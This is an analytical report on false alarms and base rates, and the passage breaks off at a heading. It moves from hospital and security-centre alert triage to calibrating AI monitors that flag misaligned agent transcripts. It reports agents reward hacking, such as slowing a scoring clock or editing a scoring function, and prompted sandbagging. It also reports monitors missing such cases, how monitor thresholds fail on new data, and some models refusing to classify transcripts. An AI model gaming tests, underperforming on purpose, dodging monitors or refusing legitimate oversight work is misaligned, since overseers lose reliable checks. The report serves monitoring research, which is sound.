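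Good evidence on patient outcomes would require a large trial. In San Francisco, 17 of the 461 patients (3.7%) had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. If quieter monitors prevented a quarter of such arrests, researchers would need roughly 6,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Filling both groups would take all five units more than two years. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since many arrests are unrelated to missed alarms. A small trial that finds no improvement is therefore weak evidence that alarm fatigue is harmless.

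### From hospital wards to agent transcripts

The studies of response times are the least relevant to people who review transcripts after a run has finished. A nurse interrupted by an alarm may have only minutes to act, while a transcript can usually wait. The comparison with nurses is closer for people who supervise agents live and for security analysts who face a constant stream of alerts.

The low-prevalence effect is probably more relevant, because looking for one misaligned run among a thousand long transcripts is a search for a rare target. The experiments used images, though, and reading an agent's work involves more judgement than spotting a weapon in a bag. A team can test its own reviewers by mixing in transcripts it already knows are misaligned. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the 95% interval for the share they catch is about 48% to 85%. The estimate will be too high if the planted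 cases are easier to spot than real ones.

Planted cases are less reliable for keeping reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven countermeasures that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Inserting short periods when targets were common and people got feedback was the only one that improved the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people did not find more cancers when test cases were added than when two people screened each image. A second independent reader may therefore be a better use of time, at least for the transcripts where a miss would do the most harm.

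A misaligned agent, unlike a patient, might also have a reason to make its work look ordinary, so reviewers could miss more than people who read mammograms do. Hospitals often learn about a missed illness when the patient gets worse, but a developer might never learn about a misaligned run that did no obvious damage.

AI reviewers don't get tired, and a model that reads each transcript in a new session doesn't remember earlier false alarms. But it can make the same mistake on every transcript. The AI judges that Advani tested were consistently too trusting of agents that sounded confident, and asking the same judge again would probably not have helped. A model might also need more evidence before it flags a transcript if its instructions say that misalignment is rare. Developers can test this by giving it the same planted transcripts with different stated base rates. If people check what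 the AI reviewer flags, they can still suffer from alarm fatigue, so its false positive rate still matters.

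## What security teams learned about sorting alerts

Computer security teams have dealt with rare attacks and frequent false alarms for decades. Their alerts resemble flags on agent transcripts more closely than hospital alarms do, because security alerts and transcript flags both come from records of what computers did. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks.

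### From rule to closed ticket

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a security operations center (SOC) at a large university, where two of the researchers worked as analysts for about 14 months. One of the SOC's detection rules flags traffic to the default web addresses of Cloudflare tunnels, which make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. An intruder could use a tunnel to control a machine from outside.

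When a computer on the campus network contacts such an address, the rule fires and the analyst on duty gets a ticket. In this first look, called triage, the analyst checks the outside address's reputation, searches the logs for the campus machine that contacted it, and finds out who owns that machine. If the machine belongs to a student running a hobby project, the analyst writes a short report and closes the ticket. If the activity looks like a break-in, the analyst escalates the ticket to more experienced colleagues, who investigate fully. A closed ticket may never be reviewed again, so a mistake in triage can leave an intruder on the network.

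### Axelsson's base-rate argument

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit how useful an intrusion detector can be. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the full calculation.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000, which is fifty times lower than in the example with signs A and B. Writing I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' rule gives

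$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{0.00002 \times P(A \mid I)}{0.00002 \times P(A \mid I) + 0.99998 \times P(A \mid \text{not } I)}$$

| False positive rate | True alarms, if the detector catches every intrusion | True alarms, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |

Missing 30% of intrusions barely changes how much the officer can trust an alarm, but a tenfold rise in the false positive rate makes alarms far less trustworthy. A detector at this site needs a likelihood ratio of about 50,000 for half its alarms to be true, compared with 80 for sign B.

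Axelsson also grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. A detector that is right about 99.9% of harmless events would still raise 100 false alarms a day, alongside at most two true ones. Axelsson thought that the site's one security officer would soon ignore them all. Nobody had tested this on security staff, so he relied on research in places like power stations and paper mills. He may have been too pessimistic, since people in the simulated chemical plant kept checking alarms when they had time, even though most were false. But even an officer who never got tired of false alarms would need eight and a half hours to check 102 alarms at five minutes each, and this officer has other duties.

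Axelsson acknowledged that the numbers are assumptions, and a site with more intrusions could tolerate a worse detector. He advised comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions people expect to catch, not with the number of harmless events, and this advice doesn't depend on the assumed numbers. When he applied his standard to published tests, several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting it.

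### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres, five of them in the UK. They recruited through senior managers they could reach, so the sample isn't random. In the survey, 14 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed.

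The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and other people's figures varied widely. One survey respondent found that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another found 50 in 200.

Some of the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed divided false positives into false alarms, in which no security event happened, and benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched something with a legitimate explanation. For example, one security operations center's tools kept reporting outdated versions of Java. The reports were accurate, but many companies knowingly run old versions, so nobody acted on them. The researchers concluded that most supposed false positives are benign triggers.

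The line between a benign trigger and a false alarm isn't always clear. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting data from a database, so every sale set off the alert for a database attack. These alerts could count as benign triggers, because the rule correctly found the words, or equally as false alarms, because nobody had attacked anything.

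In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how common benign triggers are, which interviews can't show. They counted them at a supercomputing centre in Illinois, with help from two of its analysts. The centre's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
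| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |

This partly supports the analysts' impression. The researchers counted a trigger as benign only when they had clear evidence, so the true share could be higher. But about 2.6 million of the benign triggers were notices that the logging system had failed, which hardly anyone would mistake for an attack. Without them, benign triggers made up about 31% of all alerts.

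The 0.01% is also less reliable because it comes from only three successful attacks in this period, one of which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two produced 13 between them, or about one in every 1.1 million of all alerts.

### Agents that are supposed to open the password file

Benign triggers matter for monitoring agents because agents often need to do things that look alarming. An agent replacing an expired password must open the file that contains it, and an agent repairing a broken test must edit the test. Like the true hospital alarms that needed no treatment, these flags would remain even with a more accurate monitor, so the reviewer needs to know the agent's task to judge them.

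Suppose a monitor flags every run in which an agent opens a file of credentials, meaning passwords and access keys. Of 100,000 runs, 20,000 need credentials for the task and the rest don't. In both groups, 0.1% of runs are misaligned. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Task needs credentials | Task doesn't need them | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs flagged | 20 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 60 of 100 |
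| Benign runs flagged | 19,980 of 19,980 | 400 of 79,920 | 20,380 of 99,900 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 100 | 2.9 |

This sign is excellent when the task doesn't need credentials and worthless when it does, but testing it on all runs together gives a ratio of 2.9, which makes it look weak. If reviewers read only the flags from tasks that didn't need credentials, 9.1% of their flags would be correct instead of 0.3%. But they would skip 20 misaligned runs in which the agent was allowed to open the file and then did something wrong, such as using the password somewhere else. To find those runs, reviewers need a different sign, such as where the agent used the password.

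Transcript reviewers can usually read the agent's assignment at the top of the transcript, while SOC analysts often have to work out what a machine is for. One team that Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed investigated a flood of odd network traffic and found that coworkers had installed a new security tool without telling them.

Failed attacks on a network are a less useful comparison for AI agents. Nearly all the failed attacks in Illinois came from strangers scanning the network, and the centre could block them automatically and do nothing further. A developer shouldn't dismiss an agent's failed attempt to switch off a control so easily, because the developer will probably give the same model access again soon.

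Benign triggers also make it harder to train a monitor on past alerts. Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained to treat them as malicious may raise even more useless alerts, while labelling them as ordinary benign activity ignores their resemblance to attacks. They recommend a separate category, which for agents could be "opened credentials, as the task required".

### Making each alert worth more

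After automatic blocking, the Illinois centre still had about 13,800 alerts a day for a SOC of nine people. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 140 people. SOCs can reduce the number of alerts in several ways, but each can also hide something important.

The quickest way to cut down on alerts is a suppression list, which tells the software to ignore certain alerts from certain machines. Removing every benign trigger that Yang and colleagues identified would roughly double the share of alerts that came from successful attacks. Removing the failed attacks as well would raise it to about one in 3,000, a big improvement that still leaves far too many alerts to read. But if someone breaks into a machine on the list, its alerts disappear too. Lists also depend on good records. The SOC's most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be a test scanner that a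 staff member had set up and not documented. Narrow entries with a stated reason and an expiry date are probably safest. For an agent, that means suppressing credential alerts for one task, not for everything the agent does.

Adding context keeps the alert but gives the analyst more information to judge it by. One analyst was suspicious when a customer's network went silent on a Friday, then considered that the customer might be somewhere like Dubai, with a different working week. Another team investigated a large flow of data to an outside company before discovering that the customer had just bought that company. Like knowing the task in the credentials example, context lets the analyst compare activity with what is normal in similar circumstances. However, an explanation that is right in most cases can still be wrong in a particular one. A thief could also have sent data to the newly bought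 company. Analysts should record which fact led them to close an alert, so that someone can check it later.

Grouping related alerts saves the most work when one event causes many of them. In the attack that produced 1,101 alerts, the intruder got into a database server through an account that had no password, then used the server to attack other machines. Of the alerts, 1,069 were for the same kind of login attempt. An analyst needs to see all 1,101 as one case. A group can also be better evidence than the individual alerts in it, and several of Alahmadi's interviewees had more trust in alarms that combined different sources.

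But grouping can throw away details that investigators need later. The Illinois software merged an attacker's scans into one summary and left out the list of scanned machines, so only about half of the alerts identified a victim. The researchers recovered many of the missing victims from separate connection logs, which raised the number of known victim machines from 18,115 to 69,356. The centre deletes those logs after two years. A monitor that groups an agent's flags into one case should keep a link to every step.

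Some teams add up a risk score for each user or machine instead of judging alerts one by one. Yang and colleagues tried a version of this, ranking the types of alert from most common to rarest and adding up the ranks of the different types that each machine produced in a day. All three successful attacks stood out by this score. In one of them, someone mined cryptocurrency on the centre's computers. That attack had only one related alert and didn't stand out by volume, so rarity was a better guide than a simple count.

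Three attacks are too few to establish how well such a score works, and the researchers didn't report how many harmless machines scored as high. If 1% of the 69,356 machines did, analysts would have to check about 690 of them. A single serious alert can also stay below the threshold, while a busy machine or a long agent run collects points just by doing more. Adding points for signs that usually occur together exaggerates the evidence, too. A score also can't reveal an attack that triggers no relevant alerts. Of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four did not trigger any alert that could have revealed them. Users and outside parties found those four instead.

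The most drastic remedy is to retire rules that never lead to action. SOCs review their rules with customers partly for this purpose. If analysts have checked 1,000 alerts from a rule and found nothing, the share of true alerts is probably below 0.3%, since the upper end of a 95% interval is roughly three divided by the number checked. That might justify dropping the rule when time is short, but it doesn't show that the reviews cost more than they are worth. If a review costs $50 and catching a case is worth $1 million, reviews are worth their cost when more than one in 20,000 leads to a catch. Analysts would have to check about 60,000 alerts without finding a case to show that a rule falls below that rate.

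Retiring a rule can also hide a problem that people have stopped acting on, such as the outdated Java. The furniture seller's SOC can't drop the database rule because it needs to detect real attacks on databases. A rule that rarely fires, however, takes almost no effort to keep. In 2018–2020, the Illinois centre missed a case of cryptocurrency mining and then wrote a rule for it. When someone did it again, that rule raised the only alert that caught them.

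### The alert that Target's analysts dismissed

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retailer, even though its security software had detected the intrusion. The official accounts suggest a slightly different lesson from the one people often draw about having too many alerts.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) is a staff report based mostly on press coverage and outside experts. According to the report, a FireEye malware detector sent an urgent alert each time the thieves installed a program to export the stolen data. They first did so on 30 November, two days before the data began to leave. Antivirus software had reported malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. FireEye's alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the staff thought Target's team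 might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. Target had also not let the detector delete malware automatically.

*Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* is the written Senate testimony of Target's chief financial officer, Mulligan (2014). He said the company's systems logged more than a billion activities a day. Software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the SOC, which opened dozens of cases. Some of the intruders' activity reached the SOC, Mulligan said, and staff evaluated it. In Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, a spokeswoman said the team had decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Target learned of the suspicious card activity from the Justice Department on 12 December.

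If this is right, somebody looked at the alert and made the wrong decision, rather than overlooking it among the others. A history of false alarms may have influenced that decision, but neither account includes the figures needed to tell. Better alerts might therefore have helped more than fewer alerts. A case combining both products' warnings about the same server would have been harder to dismiss than a label like "malware.binary".

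That judgment is made in hindsight. Nobody has published how often two products flagged the same Target server when nothing was wrong, so we can't know how strong the combined warning would have been.

### Can AI models do the triage?

At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues built an AI assistant that looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts the report. In the last four months of the study, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets. The researchers estimate that it saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, though they compared measured times with the analysts' memories of how long tickets used to take. The analysts also chose which tickets to give it.

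The analysts used at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of tickets but kept its verdict in only 67%. The assistant was often too cautious. Of 40 alerts that it called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign, and 15 of those were the Cloudflare tunnel alert. The assistant could identify a tunnel as unusual, but it lacked the analysts' knowledge of how often students at this university run them. The benign rate was missing here too, and a developer could supply it to an AI reviewer of transcripts.

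Nobody independently checked whether the closed tickets were harmless, so the study shows that the assistant saved time but not whether it missed attacks. Tests with known answers can measure that.

| Who sorted the alerts | Attacks missed | Benign alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one pass | 91 of 225 (40%) | about 1 of 1,022 (0.1%) |
| AIDA, a team of AI agents | 7 of 225 (3%) | about 12 of 1,022 (1.2%) |
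| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with evidence supplied | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Amazon's agent | 14 of 475 (3%) | 85 of 319 (27%) |
| Human analysts, Amazon's estimate | 10% to 15% | 20% to 30% |

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), a mostly academic study with one author at Google, is the source of the first two rows. The AI had to search the logs for evidence itself. The study tested five common ways of organising the work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest did best, and the worst missed 70% of attacks. Newer models might miss fewer.

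One recurring mistake was closing an alert because a search found nothing. One of the five methods dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30.3% when it found some. Asking the model to review its own verdict made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to avoid these mistakes. One agent proposes a verdict, another argues against it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The third can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the alert is harmless or the search has been thorough enough.

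AIDA's excellent results came from a test that was easier than it seems. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A program that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. The AI systems didn't have this information, so their misses are still informative. But the test can't show whether AIDA could tell an attacker's web errors from the harmless ones that most websites produce every day.

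The Claude result is from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026). Half of the paper's 100 alerts were attacks, and Claude received the relevant network recording instead of having to find it. Those conditions probably explain some of the gap between Claude and the older GPT-4.1, though Claude is also a stronger model.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports Amazon's test of its own product, so the numbers deserve some caution. But its benign cases were more demanding. They were designed as benign triggers and included administrators' legitimate work and automated software builds that resembled attacks. Compared with Amazon's estimate for human analysts, the agent missed fewer attacks and escalated benign cases about as often.

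Suppose a SOC has 10,000 alerts, ten of which are real attacks. At the measured rates, both AIDA and Amazon's agent would find nearly all ten, but AIDA would also escalate about 120 harmless alerts and Amazon's agent about 2,660. Much of that difference may come from the choice of harmless cases used in the tests. A developer whose agents routinely handle credentials should expect results closer to Amazon's until it tests its monitor on similar work.

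People aren't a perfect standard either. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 security operations center (SOC) employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), based on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners, reports that the central concern was people relying on AI too much. The university's analysts were wary at first and used the assistant on only three tickets in its first four weeks, when it reported its findings as text. After the researchers made it attach screenshots of its sources, the analysts used it on 105 more tickets in about nine weeks. Screenshots let analysts confirm the AI's findings without repeating the work, but they are less help in spotting evidence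 it missed. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, about a third of the missed attacks came from investigations that had turned up no records.

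## Whether thresholds set on labelled examples hold in use

Tests of AI monitors use examples that people have already labelled good or bad. Developers choose a monitor's threshold using the same kind of examples, then apply it to unlabelled transcripts. If these transcripts differ from the labelled examples, the monitor may flag many more benign runs than the developers planned for, or catch far fewer misaligned ones.

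### How to set a threshold

Suppose a monitor gives each run a score from 0 to 100, and its developer will accept flags on 5% of benign runs. The developer scores 1,000 runs that people have confirmed are benign. If exactly 50 of them score above 70, the developer can meet the 5% limit by flagging every run above 70. The developer then scores runs that people have confirmed are misaligned. If 85% of those score above 70, the monitor's sensitivity at this threshold is 85%.

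Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\right)$$

Here s(x) is the score of example x, C is the set of benign examples, α is the false positive rate the developer will accept, and Q is the score that only a share α of the set exceeds. The formula uses only benign examples, so a developer with no misaligned runs can still set a threshold, but won't know how many misaligned runs it would catch.

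### METR's labelled transcripts

In October 2025, METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach, released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a labelled set of transcripts from 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. METR was already using AI monitors to check its own evaluations and had no good way to test those monitors.

METR found some of its misbehaving runs by searching existing runs for unusual scores and for words like "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", with some help from AI models. People reviewed every case of reward hacking before including it. This produced 103 natural examples of reward hacking and a few dozen other cases, such as agents that gave up with plenty of resources left. The search found no severe sandbagging, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them or imitate a weaker model, and collected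 1,505 of these runs. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was following instructions, so METR had another model edit this out, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

For comparison, people confirmed that 1,014 runs were benign. METR presumed that another 8,229 were benign without checking them all, and estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong.

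On the reviewed runs, the best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR set the false positive rate at 5% because that was roughly the share of runs it had time to review during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR summarised these results as "80% to 90%".

Some of the missed cases were obvious. An agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead slowed the clock used to score it, so that a second counted as a millisecond. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

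METR found that most monitors rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10, the two ends of the scale. This makes it hard to set a threshold precisely. If 3% of benign runs score 10 and another 6% score 9, the developer can have a false positive rate of 3% or 9%, but not 5%.

### Which models the benign runs came from

Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced 988 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs but only 27 of the 98 runs with reward hacking (some of which count as two examples). OpenAI's o3 produced 44 of those 98 runs.

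Some meaningless features look like strong warning signs because the misbehaving and benign runs came from different mixes of models. The agent's written reasoning is missing from 53 of the 98 runs with reward hacking but from only 2 of the 1,014 benign ones. A program that flagged every transcript without reasoning would therefore catch 54% of the reward hacking with a false positive rate of 0.2%, a likelihood ratio of about 270. But the reasoning is missing because of which model METR was running, not because the agent cheated. Similarly, a program that flagged every run from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would catch all the prompted sandbagging runs and flag none of the reviewed benign ones.

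The AI monitors probably didn't exploit this. They judged each transcript without seeing the others, and giving them the name of the model that produced it didn't change how well they detected sandbagging. But the 5% false positive rate is still essentially for two Claude models, because the reviewed benign set has only one run by o3. That is too few to estimate how often the monitors would wrongly flag o3.

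### Hall and Thompson's rerun

A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated METR's test with the same prompt. They used two models METR had tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to classify the transcripts. A refusal leaves a transcript without a score, so a team using such a model has to decide in advance whether to treat refusals as flags.

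At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every model recognised a case in which o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass. However, o3 had explained the trick in its reasoning, and the auditors missed some harder cases. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary that appears to describe the same tests, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking.

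METR also ranked GPT-5 first, but METR's best monitors caught only 87%. One possible reason is that METR ran GPT-5 without letting it think before answering. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since the 95% confidence interval around 87% is about 79% to 92% with 98 runs. A developer who wants to use GPT-5 as a monitor should therefore measure its catch rate with the exact settings and prompt they plan to use.

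Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky actions that agents had taken for users in deployment. They concluded that AI auditors are much better suited to estimating how common misbehaviour is than to catching nearly every case.

But the Rogan–Gladen correction, which removes false alarms from such an estimate, works only if the auditor's false positive rate is the same on the new transcripts as on the labelled examples. Suppose 3% of runs contain misbehaviour and the false positive rate has risen from 5% to 8%. The corrected estimate is then about 6%, twice the true rate. The threshold therefore needs to hold in use as much for estimating rates as for catching cases.

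### Why 5% is too high for rare misalignment

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor with a 5% false positive rate gets this result if 3% to 4% of runs contain misbehaviour. Serious misalignment should be much rarer, and then the ratio is much worse. At a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor with a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% has a positive predictive value of

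$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.85}{0.001 \times 0.85 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 1.7\%$$

That is about 59 false alarms for each real case, which may be acceptable to METR but not to a company with far more transcripts.

If the false positive rate were 0.1% and sensitivity stayed the same, the monitor would flag about 100 benign runs for every 85 misaligned ones, and 46% of its flags would be correct. In practice, sensitivity would fall, because a stricter threshold also misses more misaligned runs. METR thinks there is still significant room for improvement when people can accept very few false positives.

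### How many benign runs to test

A developer who wants a false positive rate of 0.1% also has to check that the monitor achieves it, which takes a lot of benign runs. Suppose the true rate is p and the developer tests n independent benign runs. The chance that the monitor flags none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

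$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a monitor flags none of 1,014 benign runs, the size of METR's reviewed set, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.3% by the statistical rule of three. Supporting a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign runs, and more if the monitor flags any of them.

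| Benign runs flagged | Runs needed to support a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

The developer can set the threshold at the highest score among the same 3,000 runs. This threshold is too low only if none of the runs came from the top 0.1% of benign scores, which has a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. But a developer who tries 20 prompts on these runs and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms needs a fresh set of runs to measure that prompt's false alarm rate.

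The runs also have to be independent. A monitor that misunderstands one kind of task may flag every attempt at it, so a clean result from 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks is much weaker evidence than one from 3,000 different tasks. MALT's 403 tasks belong to only 86 families of similar tasks, so even its full set of runs is less varied than its size suggests.

### What a 6% label error does

METR's 8,229 presumed benign runs are more than enough, but some may be mislabelled. If 6% of the labels are wrong, about 494 of the runs contain misbehaviour, and a monitor that correctly flags 85% of those will appear to raise about 420 false alarms.

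Write f for the true false positive rate, s for the sensitivity and e for the share of wrong labels. The false positive rate the developer measures is

$$(1-e)f + es$$

For an excellent monitor with a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.94 × 0.1% + 0.06 × 85%, or 5.2%, which is about 50 times the true rate. A much worse monitor, with a true rate of 1%, would have a measured rate of 6.0%, so it is hard to distinguish the two with this test.

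Using these runs to set a threshold is even worse. To get an apparent rate of 0.1%, the developer has to set the threshold so high that only 8 of the 8,229 runs exceed it, so at most 8 of the 494 misbehaving runs do. If those 494 are typical of misbehaviour, the monitor will catch less than 2% of misbehaving runs in use.

The effect may be smaller in practice, because some of the mislabelled runs could contain misbehaviour that the monitor isn't designed to catch, or that is too subtle to score highly. But even if only a tenth of them are cases it is designed to catch, they add about half a percentage point, or five times the target, to the measured rate.

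Reviewers need to read only the 430 or so runs that the monitor flags, not all 8,229, since a run it doesn't flag can't be a false positive. They have to read carefully, because the monitor in this example raises only about 8 false alarms. If they mistakenly call 8 of the 420 misbehaving runs benign, the measured false positive rate doubles.

### New tasks and users

The rule of three applies only if the transcripts in use come from the same source as the test transcripts. Tehabsim and colleagues tested prompts from different sources on detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its rules. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 benign prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on benign prompts from real users. One detector's false positive rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on which language model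 it was protecting. With only 200 prompts, the true rate on the curated collection could have been anywhere from about 2% to 8%, so chance alone doesn't explain the rise.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better. It also showed that some detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks of certain kinds. Changing a detector's comparison examples to catch more attacks of one kind could make it worse at catching others.

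*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) reports the same problem with email agents, even though the new tasks were quite similar to the old ones. Xiao tested a program that flags replies containing a lot of text from earlier emails, because an agent that copies heavily may be passing on an attacker's instructions. Xiao set the threshold to allow at most 3 false alarms in 192 legitimate replies, and the program raised none. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate should have been below 1.6%.

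Xiao then tested the program on 192 legitimate replies to new requests, which asked for the same four kinds of work, such as quoting an email or reusing a template, but used different wording and formats. The program wrongly flagged 15 of the replies by GPT-6 Luna (8%) and 69 of those by GPT-6.1 Sol (36%). At the same threshold, it caught only one of the 19 replies that passed on working instructions to other agents. Quoting an email involves copying it, so at any useful threshold the program will flag an agent that does this job well.

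### Longer transcripts

Agents are taking on longer jobs, and a threshold set on short runs may not suit long ones. A longer run gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, especially if the monitor reads the transcript in pieces, as METR's monitors do. Developers can allow for this by setting separate thresholds for short and long runs.

Sensitivity can also change with session length. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. In a condition that gave them a pair of transcripts and a rule to apply, average performance declined smoothly with length, but no individual monitor followed that pattern. Two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions didn't predict the drop. Changing the threshold can't fix a monitor that performs close to chance, so developers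 need to test each monitor on runs as long as those it will read.

### Prompted misbehaviour is easier to spot

Nearly all the sandbagging in MALT came from a model that METR had told to misbehave. Only about 44 of the 1,549 runs with sandbagging or similar behaviour were natural. A monitor could therefore miss every natural case and still catch 97% of the total.

The prompted cases are probably easier to catch than real ones would be. METR says they are often obvious, and many of the agents stated their plans in their reasoning. It warns that real sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model and might be impossible to detect from a single transcript. For these reasons, METR says strong results on MALT are neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

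Natural cases are hard to collect. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a benchmark of reward hacking by agents that do research. Agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and the hacks that did occur were of only a few types, such as making up results. The benchmark therefore combines 41 runs with natural hacks and 128 runs into which the researchers inserted hacks. The inserted hacks add variety and have exact labels, but they may not fit with the rest of the agent's run.

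Even the natural cases may be easier to detect than average, because someone had to find them. An AI model screened the transcripts for *Aligning Autoresearch*, and METR searched partly for suspicious words. Hacks that these methods missed aren't among the labelled cases, and another AI monitor might well miss them too. So the measured sensitivity is probably too high, even if people carefully reviewed every labelled case.

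Developers can make staged tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how often test transcripts passed for real use when compared with real transcripts. Giving the AI model that ran the tests system prompts, tools and code from real deployments raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, without significantly changing how often the tested models hacked. Most of the test transcripts still looked less real than the real ones.

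### A different mix of runs

Labelled sets usually contain far more misbehaviour than real use does. In METR's sandbagging test there were about three misbehaving runs for every two benign ones, so the positive predictive value was far higher than it would be in use.

Adjusting for the base rate assumes that the monitor's error rates stay the same when misbehaviour becomes rarer. Those rates may change if the monitor sees several transcripts at once. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) gave models clusters of coding transcripts and found that the share of hacks in a cluster strongly affected how well the models detected hacks. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. A team that shows its monitor batches of transcripts should therefore test it on batches that are almost entirely benign.

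The measured false positive rate will also be too low if the labelled set has few hard negatives, which are benign runs that look like misbehaviour. When METR added runs with unrelated misbehaviour to its tests, the monitors did worse, because monitors looking for reward hacking also flagged some sandbagging, and vice versa. A reviewer might want to see those runs anyway, but reviewing them still takes time. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public datasets, with 92,761 examples, partly to test whether a monitor that does well on one source of reward hacking also does well on others.

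### Setting the threshold again

When a threshold stops working, the simplest remedy is to reset it using a few thousand recent transcripts from real use. These transcripts don't need labels if misalignment is rare. A developer who wants to flag 0.5% of transcripts can set the threshold at the score that 0.5% of the recent ones exceed.

Resetting the threshold to flag a fixed share of transcripts controls the number of flags, but it doesn't show how many misaligned runs the monitor catches. It can also hide an increase in misalignment. Suppose a new model is misaligned in 2% of runs, up from 0.1% for the previous model. After the developer resets the threshold, the monitor still flags 0.5% of transcripts, so the workload looks normal, but the monitor misses at least three quarters of the misaligned runs. To notice the change, the developer should also keep counting how many transcripts exceed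 the old threshold. If that number jumps, someone should read a sample to find out whether the agents are misbehaving or just doing different work.

### Fewer misses or fewer false alarms

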